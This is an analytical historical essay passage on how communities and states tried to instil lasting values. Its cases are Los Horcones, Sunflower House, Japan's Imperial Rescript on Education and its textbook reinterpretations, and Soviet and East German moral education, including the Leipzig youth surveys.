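The members credit their method. Compared with Twin Oaks, they had more training in it, applied it more consistently, and kept revising it. But expertise had not been enough to keep Lake Village behaviorist. There was also no comparison group of similar children raised at Los Horcones without behaviorism, and affectionate parents who live and work beside their children might raise loyal ones by any method.

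After visiting, Kat Kinkade of Twin Oaks doubted that behaviorism was the cause. "I think it's charisma; I think it's Juan," she said, meaning Juan Robinson, the founder who was the community's main spokesman and the father of four of the seven children. In *Communities*, Hilke Kuhlmann similarly suggests that Los Horcones may never have faced the issue of control that confronted the other communities inspired by *Walden Two*, because it had a well-liked authority figure and a founding group that accepted him. Chance, however, counted four especially influential members, two of them women. Members complained that people deferred to whoever was speaking during the majority-vote period, which shows that personal influence was strong enough to worry them. The best test of Kinkade's view would be how the community fared once Robinson no longer led it, but no published account seems to cover that.

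Family ties are at least as plausible an explanation. Linda told Chance that Mexicans wanted to join but felt pressure to stay near their families. The same pressure would have kept the founders' children at Los Horcones, where their families lived. By 1999 the two founding couples and their descendants numbered thirteen. A few outsiders still joined, including a former kibbutz member who, Los Horcones reported, arrived from Israel in 1998, but the community was made up largely of two families, which can stay together for reasons that have little to do with a creed.

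Isolation explains less. The land was about 35 miles from Hermosillo and the children studied at home, but they had friends in the city and traveled abroad, and the community owned a house in Tucson, Arizona. The older children sat in on university classes there, but not for credit. Young adults with no degree and little property of their own would have found it harder to leave than most people their age.

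The departure of people who disagreed clearly mattered among the adults. Los Horcones' *Area of Human Behavior* says that the community would have many more members if it did not require newcomers to change their behavior. It says people leave because they do not find it reinforcing to learn to be "communitarian", the members' word for cooperative and sharing. On this account, every departure is a failure to learn, so none can count as evidence against the system. Los Horcones also wrote that those who called the community a lie had generally been unable to adapt to it. Consensus makes departures by people who disagree more useful to those who remain, since a dissenter who stays can block any decision.

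Ferreira and colleagues repeat several reasons for the community's small size, which also mostly concern outsiders and circumstances: people's settled habits, misunderstanding of behaviorism and liking for big cities, and a lack of money and publicity. The reasons don't include the possibility that some people understood the life and didn't want it.

The seven children had not chosen to join, which makes them a better test of value engineering than the adult recruits of Twin Oaks, and in 1999 none had left for good. But their parents were the two couples who had stayed for 26 years, so the count leaves out any children whose parents moved away.

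### What seven children can show

If each child independently had a 65 percent chance of staying committed, all seven would do so about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). So the fact that all seven stayed committed doesn't rule out that a third of such children would normally drift away. The seven were not independent, however, because siblings share parents and influence one another. If we count each of the two families as a single case, a chance of only 22 percent would give the same result about one time in twenty (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

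The count also depends on one brother's word that the others were committed, and at least one of them was still a teenager. The seven do show that a behaviorist community can raise children who reach adulthood, see other ways of living, and still defend it. This refutes the claim that such a program must always fail within a generation, but it doesn't show how often one would succeed.

The Israeli kibbutzim are a much larger comparison, with more than a hundred thousand members at their height. From the 1920s, most of them had children sleep in children's houses, partly to free women for other work and partly to raise people who would put the group first. The practice lasted about two generations in many places. From the 1970s, more and more kibbutzim moved children into their parents' homes, and by the end of the 1990s communal sleeping had all but disappeared. Much of the pressure came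 from parents, especially mothers, who had grown up in the children's houses and wanted their own children near them at night. Although they rejected this part of their upbringing, many of them kept much of what it was for, staying on the kibbutz and maintaining common property and equal incomes for years afterwards. Most kibbutzim moved to unequal pay only after a debt crisis in the 1980s.

### Sunflower House: a procedure without a creed

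Sunflower House opened in 1969. Keith Miller, a professor of human development, was the driving force behind it and wanted to use behavioral principles to make shared housing work better. Its residents did not pool their incomes or plan to stay for life. Some ran experiments on the household, always with everyone's approval beforehand, and several of these experiments became master's or doctoral theses. *Communities* magazine reported in 1999 that the house was still running smoothly on systems former residents had designed.

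The most important of these systems shared out the housework. Richard Feallock and Miller described it in a 1976 paper in the Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis. Each job had a written description, and a resident inspected the finished work. Satisfactory work earned credits, which reduced the worker's rent. To test whether the incentive mattered, the researchers temporarily stopped making the rent reduction depend on doing the work. Residents did less work during that period and more once the reduction depended on it again. Because the researchers compared the same household under both conditions, a difference between tidy and untidy people could not explain the change.

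This experiment helps to separate preserving a procedure from preserving a value. If the residents had simply come to value doing their share, they should have kept up the housework when it stopped affecting their rent. The decline suggests that the rent discount was a large part of why they did it. They may still have cared about fairness, because a person who is glad to clean the kitchen when everyone takes a turn may stop when the others do. The residents had also agreed to live under the system, and later residents kept it, so they may have valued fair rules even if they needed a discount to follow them.

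A procedure has a great advantage in a house where people keep leaving, because a new resident can learn a job description in minutes without having read Skinner. Los Horcones had to teach each newcomer a science and a way of life, and many of them left. Labor accounting outlived behaviorism at Twin Oaks for the same reason. But a procedure that works without belief can also serve other ends. A landlord could as easily use inspections and rent credits to reward residents for attending his political meetings, and nothing in the system would give them a reason to object.

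## Japan's Imperial Rescript on Education: a fixed text under changing interpretations

In 1890, Japan's government issued the Imperial Rescript on Education, a short moral address from the emperor to his subjects. It was much vaguer than the rules at Los Horcones, which were too specific to reinterpret easily. The wording stayed the same for the 55 years that schools used it, but the government rewrote the textbooks based on it four times, and what pupils learned from it changed a great deal. The last edition taught that the emperor was a god in human form.

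### The text and its ceremonies

The Imperial Rescript on Education, which the emperor signed on 30 October 1890, is only 315 characters long. Japan Society's *The Imperial Rescript on Education* gives the official English version. The emperor begins by praising his subjects for generations of loyalty and filial piety (devotion to one's parents), which he calls the source of the nation's education. He then tells them to love their brothers and sisters, live in harmony with their spouses and be true to their friends. They should be modest, benevolent to all, studious and public-spirited, and respect the constitution and the laws. Finally, he tells them, "should emergency arise, offer yourselves courageously to the State", and so "guard and maintain the prosperity of Our Imperial Throne". He promises to follow this teaching himself, and declares it "infallible for all ages and true in all places".

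Most of the advice in the Rescript would suit a school anywhere. People have argued since it was issued about whether service to the state is one duty among a dozen or the purpose of all the others.

The education ministry sent copies of the Rescript to every public elementary and middle school. According to Abe's *Religious Freedom under the Meiji Constitution*, the minister told prefectural governors on 5 December 1890 to have schools read it aloud every month, with the teachers in ceremonial dress. Pupils memorized it. From the 1910s many schools kept their copy, along with the emperor's portrait, in a small building like a shrine. People told many stories of teachers who died saving the document or lost their jobs for misreading it.

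### Two drafters with opposite aims

The idea for the rescript came from Motoda Eifu, a Confucian scholar who lectured to the emperor for twenty years and saw him almost daily. Motoda blamed Western ethics textbooks for a decline in public morals and wanted to make Confucianism the state religion. Itō Hirobumi, the statesman behind Japan's new constitution, refused. Motoda then won over Itō's rival Yamagata Aritomo, who had promoted a similar rescript for soldiers in 1882 and was prime minister by 1890. The prefectural governors, whose schools faced several rival theories of moral education, added pressure from outside the court in February 1890 by asking the government for clear guidance, according to *The Drafting and Issuance of the Imperial Rescript on Education*, a history by the education ministry (MEXT).

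The emperor first asked the minister Enomoto Takeaki for a text, but Enomoto believed in the constitution's promise of religious freedom and did nothing. Yamagata replaced him with Yoshikawa Akimasa, who gave the job to the translator of Samuel Smiles's *Self-Help*. The draft praised hard work and individual achievement, and Yoshikawa rejected it because it did not represent the national tradition.

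Yamagata, Motoda and Yoshikawa then turned to Inoue Kowashi, a jurist who had helped draft the constitution. He thought the project was a mistake. In a letter of June 1890 he wrote that no government or emperor should instruct people in religion and ethics, and predicted that later historians would criticize it harshly. As a civil servant he could refuse the prime minister only by resigning, so he set conditions instead. The rescript must not have the force of law, favor any one religion or philosophy, use Confucian or Western terminology, or restrict anyone's constitutional rights.

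Motoda sent him guidance with a different aim, that schools should produce subjects devoted to the glory of the empire. The two sides could not agree on whether to mention the constitution and the laws, and the emperor decided in Inoue Kowashi's favor. Inoue Kowashi also asked a Harvard graduate whether Americans and Europeans could accept the text as a standard of conduct, and was relieved to hear that they could. Motoda was pleased too, and wrote to Yamagata that even if someone amended the constitution one day, this aim of education would continue "uninterrupted and without doubt".

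Inoue Kowashi's main safeguard was to leave off the ministers' countersignatures, which a rescript needed to be legally binding. Abe argues that this did the opposite of what he intended. With only the emperor's signature, the document seemed to stand above ordinary law, and the ministry could treat it as sacred.

### The Uchimura incident and the official commentary

At first, not everyone treated the Rescript that way. When Tokyo Imperial University held its reading in November 1890, the president held up the paper and invited anyone interested to come and look, but nobody did.

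Two months later, at a ceremony at an elite preparatory school in Tokyo, the acting principal told the staff and students to go up one by one and bow to the emperor's signature. Uchimura Kanzō, a Christian teacher, would not bow as the others did. He did not object to the text and encouraged people to live by it, but he thought the emperor must have meant it to be obeyed in daily life, not worshipped. Students and colleagues demanded his dismissal. He agreed to bow after the principal assured him that it was not an act of worship, but he had influenza, so a colleague bowed for him. While he lay unconscious, someone forged a letter of resignation in his name, and Yoshikawa told the school to accept it.

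Less than four months after the emperor issued the Rescript, a man had lost his job over a gesture. He accepted the Rescript's values but did not show the outward compliance expected of him.

Yoshikawa had meanwhile commissioned an official commentary from Inoue Tetsujirō, a philosophy professor. It appeared in 1891, and the ministry distributed millions of copies. In the extract that Japan Society reprints, Inoue Tetsujirō warns that foreign powers are swallowing weaker countries and that Japan must "consider the whole world our enemy". A true Japanese, he writes, values his own life "lightly as dust" and is ready to sacrifice it for the nation. He says the Rescript is meant to strengthen the nation by teaching family virtues and loyalty, and to instill patriotism before an emergency comes. His commentary made the emperor's last instruction, to serve the state in an emergency, a large part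 of the reason for the others.

In the quarrel over Uchimura, Inoue Tetsujirō reinterpreted another phrase, "extend your benevolence to all". He said it meant loving people more the closer they are to you, as you love your own parents more than other people's. By the same logic, he argued, a person should love Japan more than other countries, and Christians, who preached equal love for everyone, were undermining patriotism. The Christian writer Kashiwagi Gien replied that if the Rescript meant this, it violated the constitution. Most Christian leaders did not challenge the interpretation, but searched the Bible for passages about obeying kings and parents to show that they were patriots too.

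A text this general leaves a lot of power to whoever writes the official explanation, which is also a concern with written constitutions for AI models.

### One story in five editions

Schools taught the Rescript mainly through shūshin, or morals, which had its own textbooks. Private publishers produced them until a 1902 bribery scandal with about 200 defendants helped persuade the government to take over (Murata, *修身教科書*). The ministry's editions came into use in 1904, 1910, 1918, 1934 and 1941. The first three revisions followed the war with Russia, the First World War and the invasion of Manchuria, according to Hodenius's *Von „guten Kindern“ (yoi kodomo) und der „Kultivierung des Selbst“ (shūshin)* (2013).

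All five editions of the textbooks used the story of Kusunoki Masashige, a fourteenth-century warrior. Ordered into a battle he expected to lose, he said goodbye to his eleven-year-old son, Masatsura, and died fighting for his emperor. The textbooks left out the ending in an old war chronicle, where he dies cursing his enemies and returns as a vengeful ghost. Guo (2025), in *近代日本国定修身教科書における「忠君愛国」教育の変遷*, compared how the editions used him.

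- In 1904 the lesson was about loyalty to the sovereign. Masashige tells his son to stay loyal after his death, and says there is no other way to be a good son.
- In the second edition the title became "Loyalty and Filial Piety". Masashige now calls loyalty to the emperor the first filial duty his son owes him.
- In the third edition the emperor praises Masashige for a victory, and he replies that he owes it to the emperor's virtue. A lesson for older pupils explains that emperor and subject are like parent and child, so loyalty and filial piety are the same feeling.
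- In the fourth edition he owes the victory to the emperor's *miitsu*, a word for august, almost divine power. He also gives his son a dagger that he had received from the emperor.
- In the fifth edition older boys read that they must vow to serve the country through seven lives, a version of the dying vow attributed to Masashige. Many suicide pilots used the same slogan.

Hisatake (1989) points out in *教科書にみられる「家族像」* that the Rescript names loyalty and filial piety as two virtues and never says they are one. Nakajima's *Inoue Enryo with His Mystic Nationalism* (2017) reports that another philosopher, Inoue Enryō, argued in a 1902 commentary that they were one because all Japanese descended from the imperial house. Hisatake finds this doctrine in the state textbooks from the second edition onward, though Masashige's words to his son in the 1904 edition already come close to it.

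A young man whose parents want him alive has a reason not to die for the emperor. Making loyalty to the emperor the highest form of filial piety removed this conflict in theory, but Fridell (1970) writes in *Government Ethics Textbooks in Late Meiji Japan* that soldiers at the front still found it hard to reconcile the two. He suggests this may be one reason later textbook editions, especially that of 1941, relied less on the family and appealed directly to nation and emperor.

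### What the lesson counts show

In *修身教科書にあらわれた理想的日本人像*, Misumi, Hashiguchi and colleagues (1979) sorted every lesson in the elementary books by theme, and their counts fit Fridell's account. The table gives the percentage of lessons that touched on each theme; a lesson could have several.

| Theme | 1904 | 1910 | 1918 | 1934 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The emperor | 4 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 23 |
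| Loyalty | 5 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Militarism | 15 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 27 |
| Filial piety | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Benevolence and kindness | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Law | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In grades two to four alone, lessons touching on the emperor rose from 3 to 10 between the first two editions, and those on loyalty rose from 4 to 9. The 1904 figures come from books for only three grades and the later ones from books for six, so older pupils reading more about the state could explain some of the first jump, though this is not the main reason.

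The emphasis on the emperor and loyalty grew in two big steps, in 1910 and 1941, and hardly changed in between. These themes took up as much of the 1918 edition as of the previous one, though the tone may well have softened. This is hard to reconcile with the common view of the 1918 edition as liberal and internationalist. Murata describes it that way, and writes that the ministry removed most of the nationalist and family-centered material added in 1910.

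The drop in lessons on law, from five in 1904 to one in 1941, is the clearest sign of what happened to Inoue Kowashi's aims, because he had fought to include respect for the constitution and the laws in the Rescript. Benevolence kept its share of the lessons, but its use could still change. One lesson in the last edition praises neighbors who saved their streets from a great fire by working together. Misumi and colleagues see this lesson as preparation for wartime unity.

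By then the ministry had an official doctrine to teach. In 1935, under pressure from the army, the government condemned a well-established legal theory that treated the emperor as an organ of the state. It declared the theory contrary to the *kokutai*, a vague term for Japan's unique character under its emperors, and the ministry ordered schools to teach accordingly. In 1937 the ministry published *Kokutai no Hongi* ("Fundamentals of Our National Polity"), which described the emperor as a living deity and blamed Western individualism for the country's troubles. It taught that dying for the emperor was no real sacrifice, because people lived their true lives through him. The Rescript had also asked subjects to offer themselves in an emergency, but it presented the emperor as a man bound by the same moral teaching as everyone else.

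The youngest children learned a simpler version. A morals book from 1942 opened with the gods creating Japan, and Hodenius quotes a teacher's manual in which the goal was for pupils to feel joy at being born in the "divine country".

### Captured, or working as designed?

One view is that militarists captured a broadly moral text. Supporters of this view can cite Inoue Kowashi's conditions and the fact that most of the virtues listed are ordinary decent ones. They can also cite the 1904 textbooks, which annoyed nationalists by putting modern social ethics ahead of Confucian ethics. Benjamin Franklin and Florence Nightingale each appeared in four of the five textbook editions. If the same 315 characters could support lessons on Nightingale and lessons on dying for the emperor, the text did not require schools to teach militarism.

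The other view is that the Rescript's makers designed it to produce obedience, and it did. Motoda stated that aim openly in his guidance. Yamagata had already sponsored the soldiers' rescript, and Yoshikawa rejected a draft for praising individual achievement. In her study of school songs, van der Does Ishikawa finds that the songs' wartime effect was to make pupils ready for mobilization. This seemed to mirror the aim in the preface to the first official songbook, published in 1881, nine years before the Rescript.

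The dates show that the army can't have been the first to turn the text toward sacrifice. The order for monthly ceremonies came five weeks after the Rescript, and the commentary that called on people to hold their lives as light as dust came the following year, but the army did not dominate the government until the 1930s. Yoshikawa, who had supervised the drafting, was responsible for both the order and the commentary. The historian Ienaga Saburō seems to have moved toward this view himself. Abe reports that he first saw a modern, universal philosophy in the wording, but later stressed that the oligarchs as a group wanted to hold back the political parties and the people.

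But the design view doesn't explain everything either. Nothing in the Rescript made the emperor a god. Motoda counted the duties of father and son among the basics of education, so he is unlikely to have planned a morals course in which filial piety shrank to 2 percent of the lessons. The state also didn't always lead. Drawing on history textbooks from 1900 to 1926, Ma argues in *A Reactive Engineer* that the government was often passive and reacting to others. The critics who demanded more loyalty in the 1904 morals books included private societies.

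Patriotic sacrifice was part of the program from the start, so schools that taught it were not capturing the Rescript. Inoue Kowashi had made freedom of conscience a condition of his help, but officials who had agreed to that condition abandoned it within months. The word "capture" best fits two later developments, the worship of the emperor as a god and the use of the Rescript to support wars of conquest.

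Textbooks and ceremonies show what schools taught, but they are weaker evidence of how far pupils believed what they recited. Misumi and colleagues ended their study by calling for evidence of how this teaching affected children.

### Suspension and return

In December 1945, four months after Japan's surrender, the occupation authorities suspended shūshin, along with Japanese history and geography. The other two subjects soon returned, but shūshin did not. In June 1948, both houses of the Diet (Japan's parliament) passed resolutions repudiating the Rescript. They could not repeal it, because Inoue Kowashi had kept it from becoming a law. Japan had replaced its old constitution about a year earlier, so the Rescript did outlast it, as Motoda had expected.

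In 1958, ten years after the resolutions, the ministry brought moral education back as a special school hour without grades or official textbooks. It listed 36 virtues for elementary schools and 21 for middle schools. It also published lesson plans, which the textbook historian Karasawa described as reference material for schools to adapt, not an absolute authority.

The Rescript returned to the news in 2017, 69 years after the Diet had rejected it, when it emerged that a private kindergarten in Osaka had its pupils recite it. Conservatives argued that its spirit was to make Japan a moral nation, not a warlike one. The Japan Times (2017) countered that it had become part of nationalist ideologies. That March the cabinet stated that schools could use the Rescript as teaching material if they did so in line with the constitution and the basic law on education. A history teacher who hands it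 out as a document from 1890 easily meets that condition, but the two sides disagree about whether a teacher who has a class recite it as moral guidance also does.

Moral education became a formal subject in elementary schools in 2018, sixty years after it returned to schools, and in middle schools a year later. Local authorities now choose among eight licensed textbook series. The books' colorful pictures seem to reflect diversity and equality between the sexes, but *The Asia-Pacific War in Japan's New Moral Education Textbooks* finds that several of the stories convey nationalist messages and glorify the Japanese military's conduct in the war.

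## Moral education in the Soviet Union and East Germany

East Germany surveyed the young people it taught, which nobody had done with the children who read Japan's morals books. From the late 1960s, a state institute in Leipzig asked thousands of pupils, apprentices and students whether they believed what their teachers told them, and the government kept the answers secret. The share of apprentices who were fully convinced that socialism was winning worldwide fell from 47 percent in 1985 to 3 percent in October 1989.

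East Germany had taken much of its program from the Soviet Union, where the evidence on belief is older and patchier.

### Makarenko's collective and the Moral Code

In 1920 Anton Makarenko, a schoolteacher in Ukraine, took charge of a colony for homeless and delinquent children near Poltava. He later ran a commune in Kharkiv whose teenagers manufactured electric drills and cameras. He divided the children into detachments, each with a child as commander, and he preferred to correct the detachment rather than the individual child. In a lecture he described how he would deal with a boy called Petrenko who came late to work. He would say nothing to Petrenko, but tell the boy's commander that someone in his detachment had been late. If it happened again, he would call the whole detachment together. The other children, whose record Petrenko had spoiled, would then deal with him.

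Makarenko wanted children to hold one another to adult standards when no adult was in the room. After his death in 1939, his approach became the official model for Soviet schools. Pupils competed by row for the best marks and the neatest work, so a careless pupil let down the whole row.

Nearly every child joined the Pioneers at about nine or ten. From fourteen, young people could join the Komsomol, the Communist Party's youth league, which had about 40 million members by the early 1980s. Staying out could hurt their chances of getting into university.

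In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party set out the values it wanted in the Moral Code of the Builder of Communism. Its twelve principles included devotion to communism, conscientious work, honesty, modesty, mutual respect in the family, and hostility to the enemies of communism. Fyodor Burlatsky, one of the drafters, later recalled that they wrote it in a morning and borrowed from the Bible as well as from Marx. Like Japan's Imperial Rescript, the code combined ordinary decency with political loyalty, and the party decided what loyalty required. The party program that contained the code also promised that the present generation would live under communism, so people would eventually be able to see whether the promise had been kept.

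### Bronfenbrenner's experiments

The Moscow-born American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner tested whether Soviet children actually policed one another. He published the results in 1967 and discussed them in *Two Worlds of Childhood* (1970). He studied twelve-year-olds in six Soviet and six American classes, with more than 150 children in each country.

Each child read thirty short dilemmas and said what they would do and how sure they were. In one, the child and some friends find a sheet their teacher has lost, with the questions and answers for the next day's quiz, and the friends want to say nothing. Bronfenbrenner scored each answer from −2.5, for a child who was sure they would go along with the friends, to +2.5, for one who was sure they would refuse.

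The children answered a set of ten dilemmas under each of three conditions, and a child's score for each condition could range from −25 to +25. Bronfenbrenner promised that only the researchers would see the answers to one set. He said that parents and teachers would see the answers to another set on a chart at a meeting, and that the chart for the remaining set would be shown to the class.

Under all three conditions, Soviet children were more inclined than American children to refuse to misbehave. In both countries, children refused more often when they expected adults to see their answers. But when they expected their classmates to see them, American children became more willing to misbehave and Soviet children less willing. Classmates restrained the Soviet children about as much as parents and teachers did. In a later study, Bronfenbrenner found that pupils at Soviet boarding schools,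 who lived in the collective day and night, gave even more approved answers than pupils at ordinary Soviet day schools.

This is good evidence that Makarenko's method turned classmates into enforcers of adult rules, but weaker evidence that the children held those rules as their own values, because a child who refuses to cheat when the class is watching may be protecting his reputation. The private condition was a better test of that, and the Soviet children did well on it. However, a Soviet child had more reason than an American one to doubt a stranger's promise that nobody at school would see the answers. The dilemmas also concerned quizzes, broken windows and stolen fruit, so they didn't test whether the children cared about the success of communism.

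### Voting yes without listening

Bronfenbrenner's subjects were in their thirties when the Soviet Union collapsed. They belonged to what the anthropologist Alexei Yurchak, who grew up in Leningrad, calls the last Soviet generation. He reconstructed that generation's lives from interviews, letters and diaries in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005).

In his account, Stalin had been the final editor of the party's language, and after he died in 1953 nobody had the authority to replace him. An official who wrote a speech in his own words might make a political mistake, so the safest course was to copy an earlier speech. The wording became more and more fixed, and people stopped attending to what it meant. At Komsomol meetings, members read novels under the desk, raised their hands when someone asked who was in favor, and went back to reading. Raising their hands now marked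 them as normal people who would cause no trouble, rather than showing what they thought of the resolution, and it left them free to get on with other things.

One of Yurchak's main subjects was a Komsomol secretary who learned to write speeches by copying those of his predecessors. He treated some of his duties as empty formalities but worked hard at others because he thought they did people good. He also loved Western rock music and saw no contradiction between that and his Komsomol work.

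Though this looks like outward compliance, many of Yurchak's subjects sincerely valued equality, education, friendship and unselfish work, and considered these values socialist. They found dissidents odd for insisting on asking whether official statements were true. Yurchak objects to the idea that people pretended to be loyal while feeling contempt in private. The same person could hold some of the program's values, perform its doctrine without thinking about it, and reinterpret Komsomol work as a way to organize something worthwhile. Yurchak's subjects were mostly educated city people, many of them looking back from the 1990s, and he can't say how common each attitude was.

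Outward compliance also misleads the people who practice it. Timur Kuran, the economist who described preference falsification, points out that someone who hides his doubts hears only other people's approval and concludes that he is nearly alone. Once a few people speak up safely, the rest discover how many agree with them, and support for the regime can collapse within weeks. In a survey Kuran cites, taken after the Berlin Wall fell, only 5 percent of East Germans said that a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution, and 76 percent said it had completely surprised them.

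Some officials, too, complied only outwardly, and used the program for their own gain when they had the chance. In the late 1980s, when the law began to allow private trade, Komsomol officials used the league's money and legal privileges to go into business. Steven Solnick describes in *Stealing the State* (1998) how the organization collapsed as its own staff took its assets. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, later the richest man in Russia, started in business through a Komsomol business center in Moscow.

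### Emigrants and "Soviet man"

The Soviet Interview Project, an American study led by the economist James Millar, asked 2,793 recent emigrants to the United States about their last normal period in the Soviet Union, before the decision to leave disrupted their lives. Most were Jewish and from large cities, and all of them had left, so their average loyalty is a poor guide to the country's, but comparisons among them are more useful. The younger and better educated emigrants, who had spent the most time in Soviet schools, supported the system less than the others. When Harvard researchers interviewed refugees from Stalin's Soviet Union after the Second World War, the young had been more favorable to the system than their elders.

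Emigrants of all ages tended to reject censorship and collective farms. But when interviewers asked what they would keep of the Soviet system, many named free health care and free education.

In November 1989, the Soviet sociologist Yuri Levada began a survey of the "simple Soviet man". He and his colleagues described a type who relied on the state as a child relies on a parent, wanted everyone to be equal but accepted rank, and had learned to get around the rules while seeming to obey them. They expected the type to die out with the older generation. Levada's team repeated the survey in 1994, 1999 and later years, and he came to think he had been wrong, because many younger Russians had the same traits.

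Levada's surveys don't show that the Moral Code worked. The code prescribed honesty and a sense of public duty, and a person who gets around the rules while pretending to obey has learned nearly the opposite. This habit could come from decades of meetings where people voted without listening. It could also be a sensible response to Russia in the 1990s, when officials were again powerful and unpredictable, in which case young people could have developed it without inheriting it. The political scientist Gulnaz Sharafutdinova adds that Cold War theories of totalitarianism and the disappointment of liberal intellectuals shaped much of Levada's portrait.

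None of this work can show when people lost their belief, because independent surveys began only when the system was already failing, about twenty years after the Leipzig institute started.

### Civics and the FDJ

East Germany's leader Walter Ulbricht announced ten commandments of socialist morality in 1958, three years before the Soviet code. From 1959 the state built up a single type of ten-year school for nearly all children. From the seventh class they took civics (*Staatsbürgerkunde*), which taught Marxism-Leninism as a science. According to the textbooks, the laws of history guaranteed that socialism would replace capitalism, and pupils received marks for explaining why.

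At fourteen, most East Germans pledged themselves to socialism in the *Jugendweihe*, a secular alternative to church confirmation, and joined the Free German Youth (FDJ), the only youth organization the state allowed. Mählert's *FDJ 1945-1989* puts its membership in 1989 at about 2.3 million, almost 80 percent of the age group. The FDJ ran hundreds of youth clubs, a travel agency and the country's best-selling newspaper. Members had to attend regular political training, which the FDJ made more appealing with leisure activities, and joining was a way to show the "social engagement" that the authorities expected. *Youth — Worldview — Action*, an FDJ handbook for young workers and apprentices, set a more ambitious goal of combining knowledge, political conviction and practical work for society.

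In February 1989 an FDJ newspaper asked the party leader Erich Honecker which basic truth young people most needed to learn. He answered that socialism was the only alternative to capitalism.

### What the Leipzig surveys found

The Central Institute for Youth Research (Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung) opened in Leipzig in 1966 and carried out more than 400 studies. Two of its researchers compared groups of the same age and schooling over fourteen years in *Die Entwicklung ausgewählter ideologischer Überzeugungen Jugendlicher von 1970 bis 1983/84* (Förster and Roski, 1985). The table combines their figures with results from the institute's other surveys. It gives the percentage of each group who agreed without reservation, or who described their attachment as strong.

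| Attitude and group | 1970 | 1975 | 1978–79 | 1981–83 | 1984–85 | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proud to be a citizen of the socialist state** | | | | | | | |
| Apprentices | 41 | 58 | 45 | 45 | – | – | – |
| Young workers | 37 | 53 | 40 | 48 | – | – | – |
| Students | 45 | 66 | 52 | 62 | – | – | – |
| **Closely attached to East Germany** | | | | | | | |
| Apprentices | – | – | – | 46 | 51 | 18 | – |
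| Young workers | – | – | – | 55 | 57 | 19 | – |
| Students | – | – | – | 70 | 70 | 52 | 34 |
| **Socialism is winning worldwide** | | | | | | | |
| Apprentices | 46 | 63 | 54 | 52 | 47 | 10 | 3 |
| Young workers | 35 | 55 | 39 | 50 | 42 | 6 | – |
| Students | 65 | 77 | 66 | 68 | – | – | 15 |
| **Identify with Marxism-Leninism** | | | | | | | |
| Apprentices | – | 46 | 33 | 28 | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Students | – | 61 | 57 | – | – | – | 35 |

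Most of these attitudes rose sharply up to 1975, when Honecker's government was building housing and raising living standards and much of the world had just recognized East Germany as a state. They fell in the late 1970s, but several then rose again. Young workers' pride in the state, for example, went from 40 percent in 1978 to 48 percent in 1983.

The second rise came when many young people feared that new American missiles in Western Europe could lead to nuclear war. Honecker kept talking to the West even though the Soviet leadership was more hostile. Hofmann writes in the journal Comparativ that most of the population, including the young, approved of this policy. Fear of war temporarily strengthened their identification with socialism.

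The measured belief that socialism was winning may have recovered partly because the institute changed its question. Until 1981 it asked whether the socialist order would prevail worldwide. From 1983 it asked whether socialism was advancing worldwide "despite temporary setbacks in individual countries", which doubters could accept more easily. Förster and Roski combined both sets of answers into one trend. The question about pride kept its wording, so the rise in pride among workers and students is more reliable.

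After 1985, nearly every measure of commitment fell quickly. The share of apprentices strongly attached to East Germany dropped from 48 percent in 1986 to 18 percent in October 1988. Belief that socialism would triumph fell even further. That belief was a prediction, so bad news could refute it, and from 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was himself describing how badly the Soviet system was working.

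### Apprentices turned first

By then, identification with Marxism-Leninism had been falling among apprentices for a decade, from 46 percent in 1975 to 14 percent in 1985. Among students it was still 57 percent in 1979, only 4 points lower than in 1975. Förster and Roski also noticed that apprentices did not share in the recovery of the early 1980s. Strong attachment to East Germany began to collapse among apprentices a year or two before it did among students.

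The change often came soon after pupils left school. *Zur politisch-ideologischen Bewußtseinsentwicklung bei älteren Schülern und Lehrlingen* (Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung, 1987) reports how many older pupils and apprentices said they would take socialism's side if they came across a political argument. The share fell from 34 percent in the tenth class, in 1983, to 23 percent a year later, when the young people were in their first year of vocational training. Pupils with the most approved views were the least likely to keep them, and fewer than half still held them a year later. An earlier study from the institute, Müller's *Über Bewußtseinsveränderungen im Verlaufe des frühen Jugendalters* (1986), had already examined the move from school to work separately.

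Apprentices who entered a factory at sixteen had more chances than students to compare the civics textbook with the broken machines and missing parts. The two groups also differed before they started, because universities considered applicants' political records when offering places. Students had more to lose, too, if they said the wrong thing.

The 1987 report also compares young people of the same age a decade apart, so growing older can't explain the differences. Among first-year apprentices, 72 percent felt strongly attached to their socialist fatherland in the early 1970s and 37 percent in the early 1980s. In the tenth class, the figure fell from 71 to 45 percent. By these figures, much of the decline happened before 1985, whereas in the table apprentices' attachment was 51 percent that year. The questions and samples differed, so the surveys date the start of the decline less precisely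 than the collapse after 1986.

The institute's researchers partly blamed history and civics lessons, which they thought were too remote from life. They also asked apprentices about the previous two years. Only 6 percent had very often found that society wanted their opinion, and 21 percent never had. Three percent had very often found life in the FDJ interesting and varied. Comparing the two German states, 69 percent of apprentices associated secure jobs with East Germany and 5 percent with West Germany, but twice as many associated a high standard of living with the West as with the East.

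### Friedrich's memo

On 21 November 1988 the institute's director, Walter Friedrich, sent a long memorandum to Egon Krenz, a member of the Politburo, the small group that ran the party and the country. In the memorandum, *The Director of the Central Institute for Research on Youth (Leipzig)* (Friedrich, 1988), he told Krenz that officials were still whitewashing reports as they passed them "up the ladder", and that the leadership did not want to see reality with all its contradictions.

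Friedrich wrote that if leaving the FDJ had no consequences, young people would certainly be leaving "en masse". They still believed in peace, solidarity, equality and social security, but they were losing faith in specifically socialist ideas, including Marxism-Leninism as a philosophy of life and the superiority of socialism. They particularly resented leaders who did not live by what they preached. Less than a year before the Berlin Wall opened, Friedrich warned that without more openness, young people would distance themselves on a threatening scale within one to three years.

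Friedrich had nothing to gain from admitting this, so the memo is good evidence. His remark about leaving the FDJ also describes outward compliance on a national scale, since the membership rate of almost 80 percent reflected what people stood to lose by staying out.

His complaint about whitewashing also applied to his own institute. Förster and Roski's 1985 report praises the party's successful ideological work and the education of steadfast fighters for communism, and mentions only in passing the lack of progress among apprentices. By 1989 the institute was blunter. After surveying 1,900 young people in summer 1988, it warned in *Das staatsbürgerliche Bewußtsein der Jugendlichen* (Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung, 1989) that some were nearing a point where their behavior might suddenly turn against socialism.

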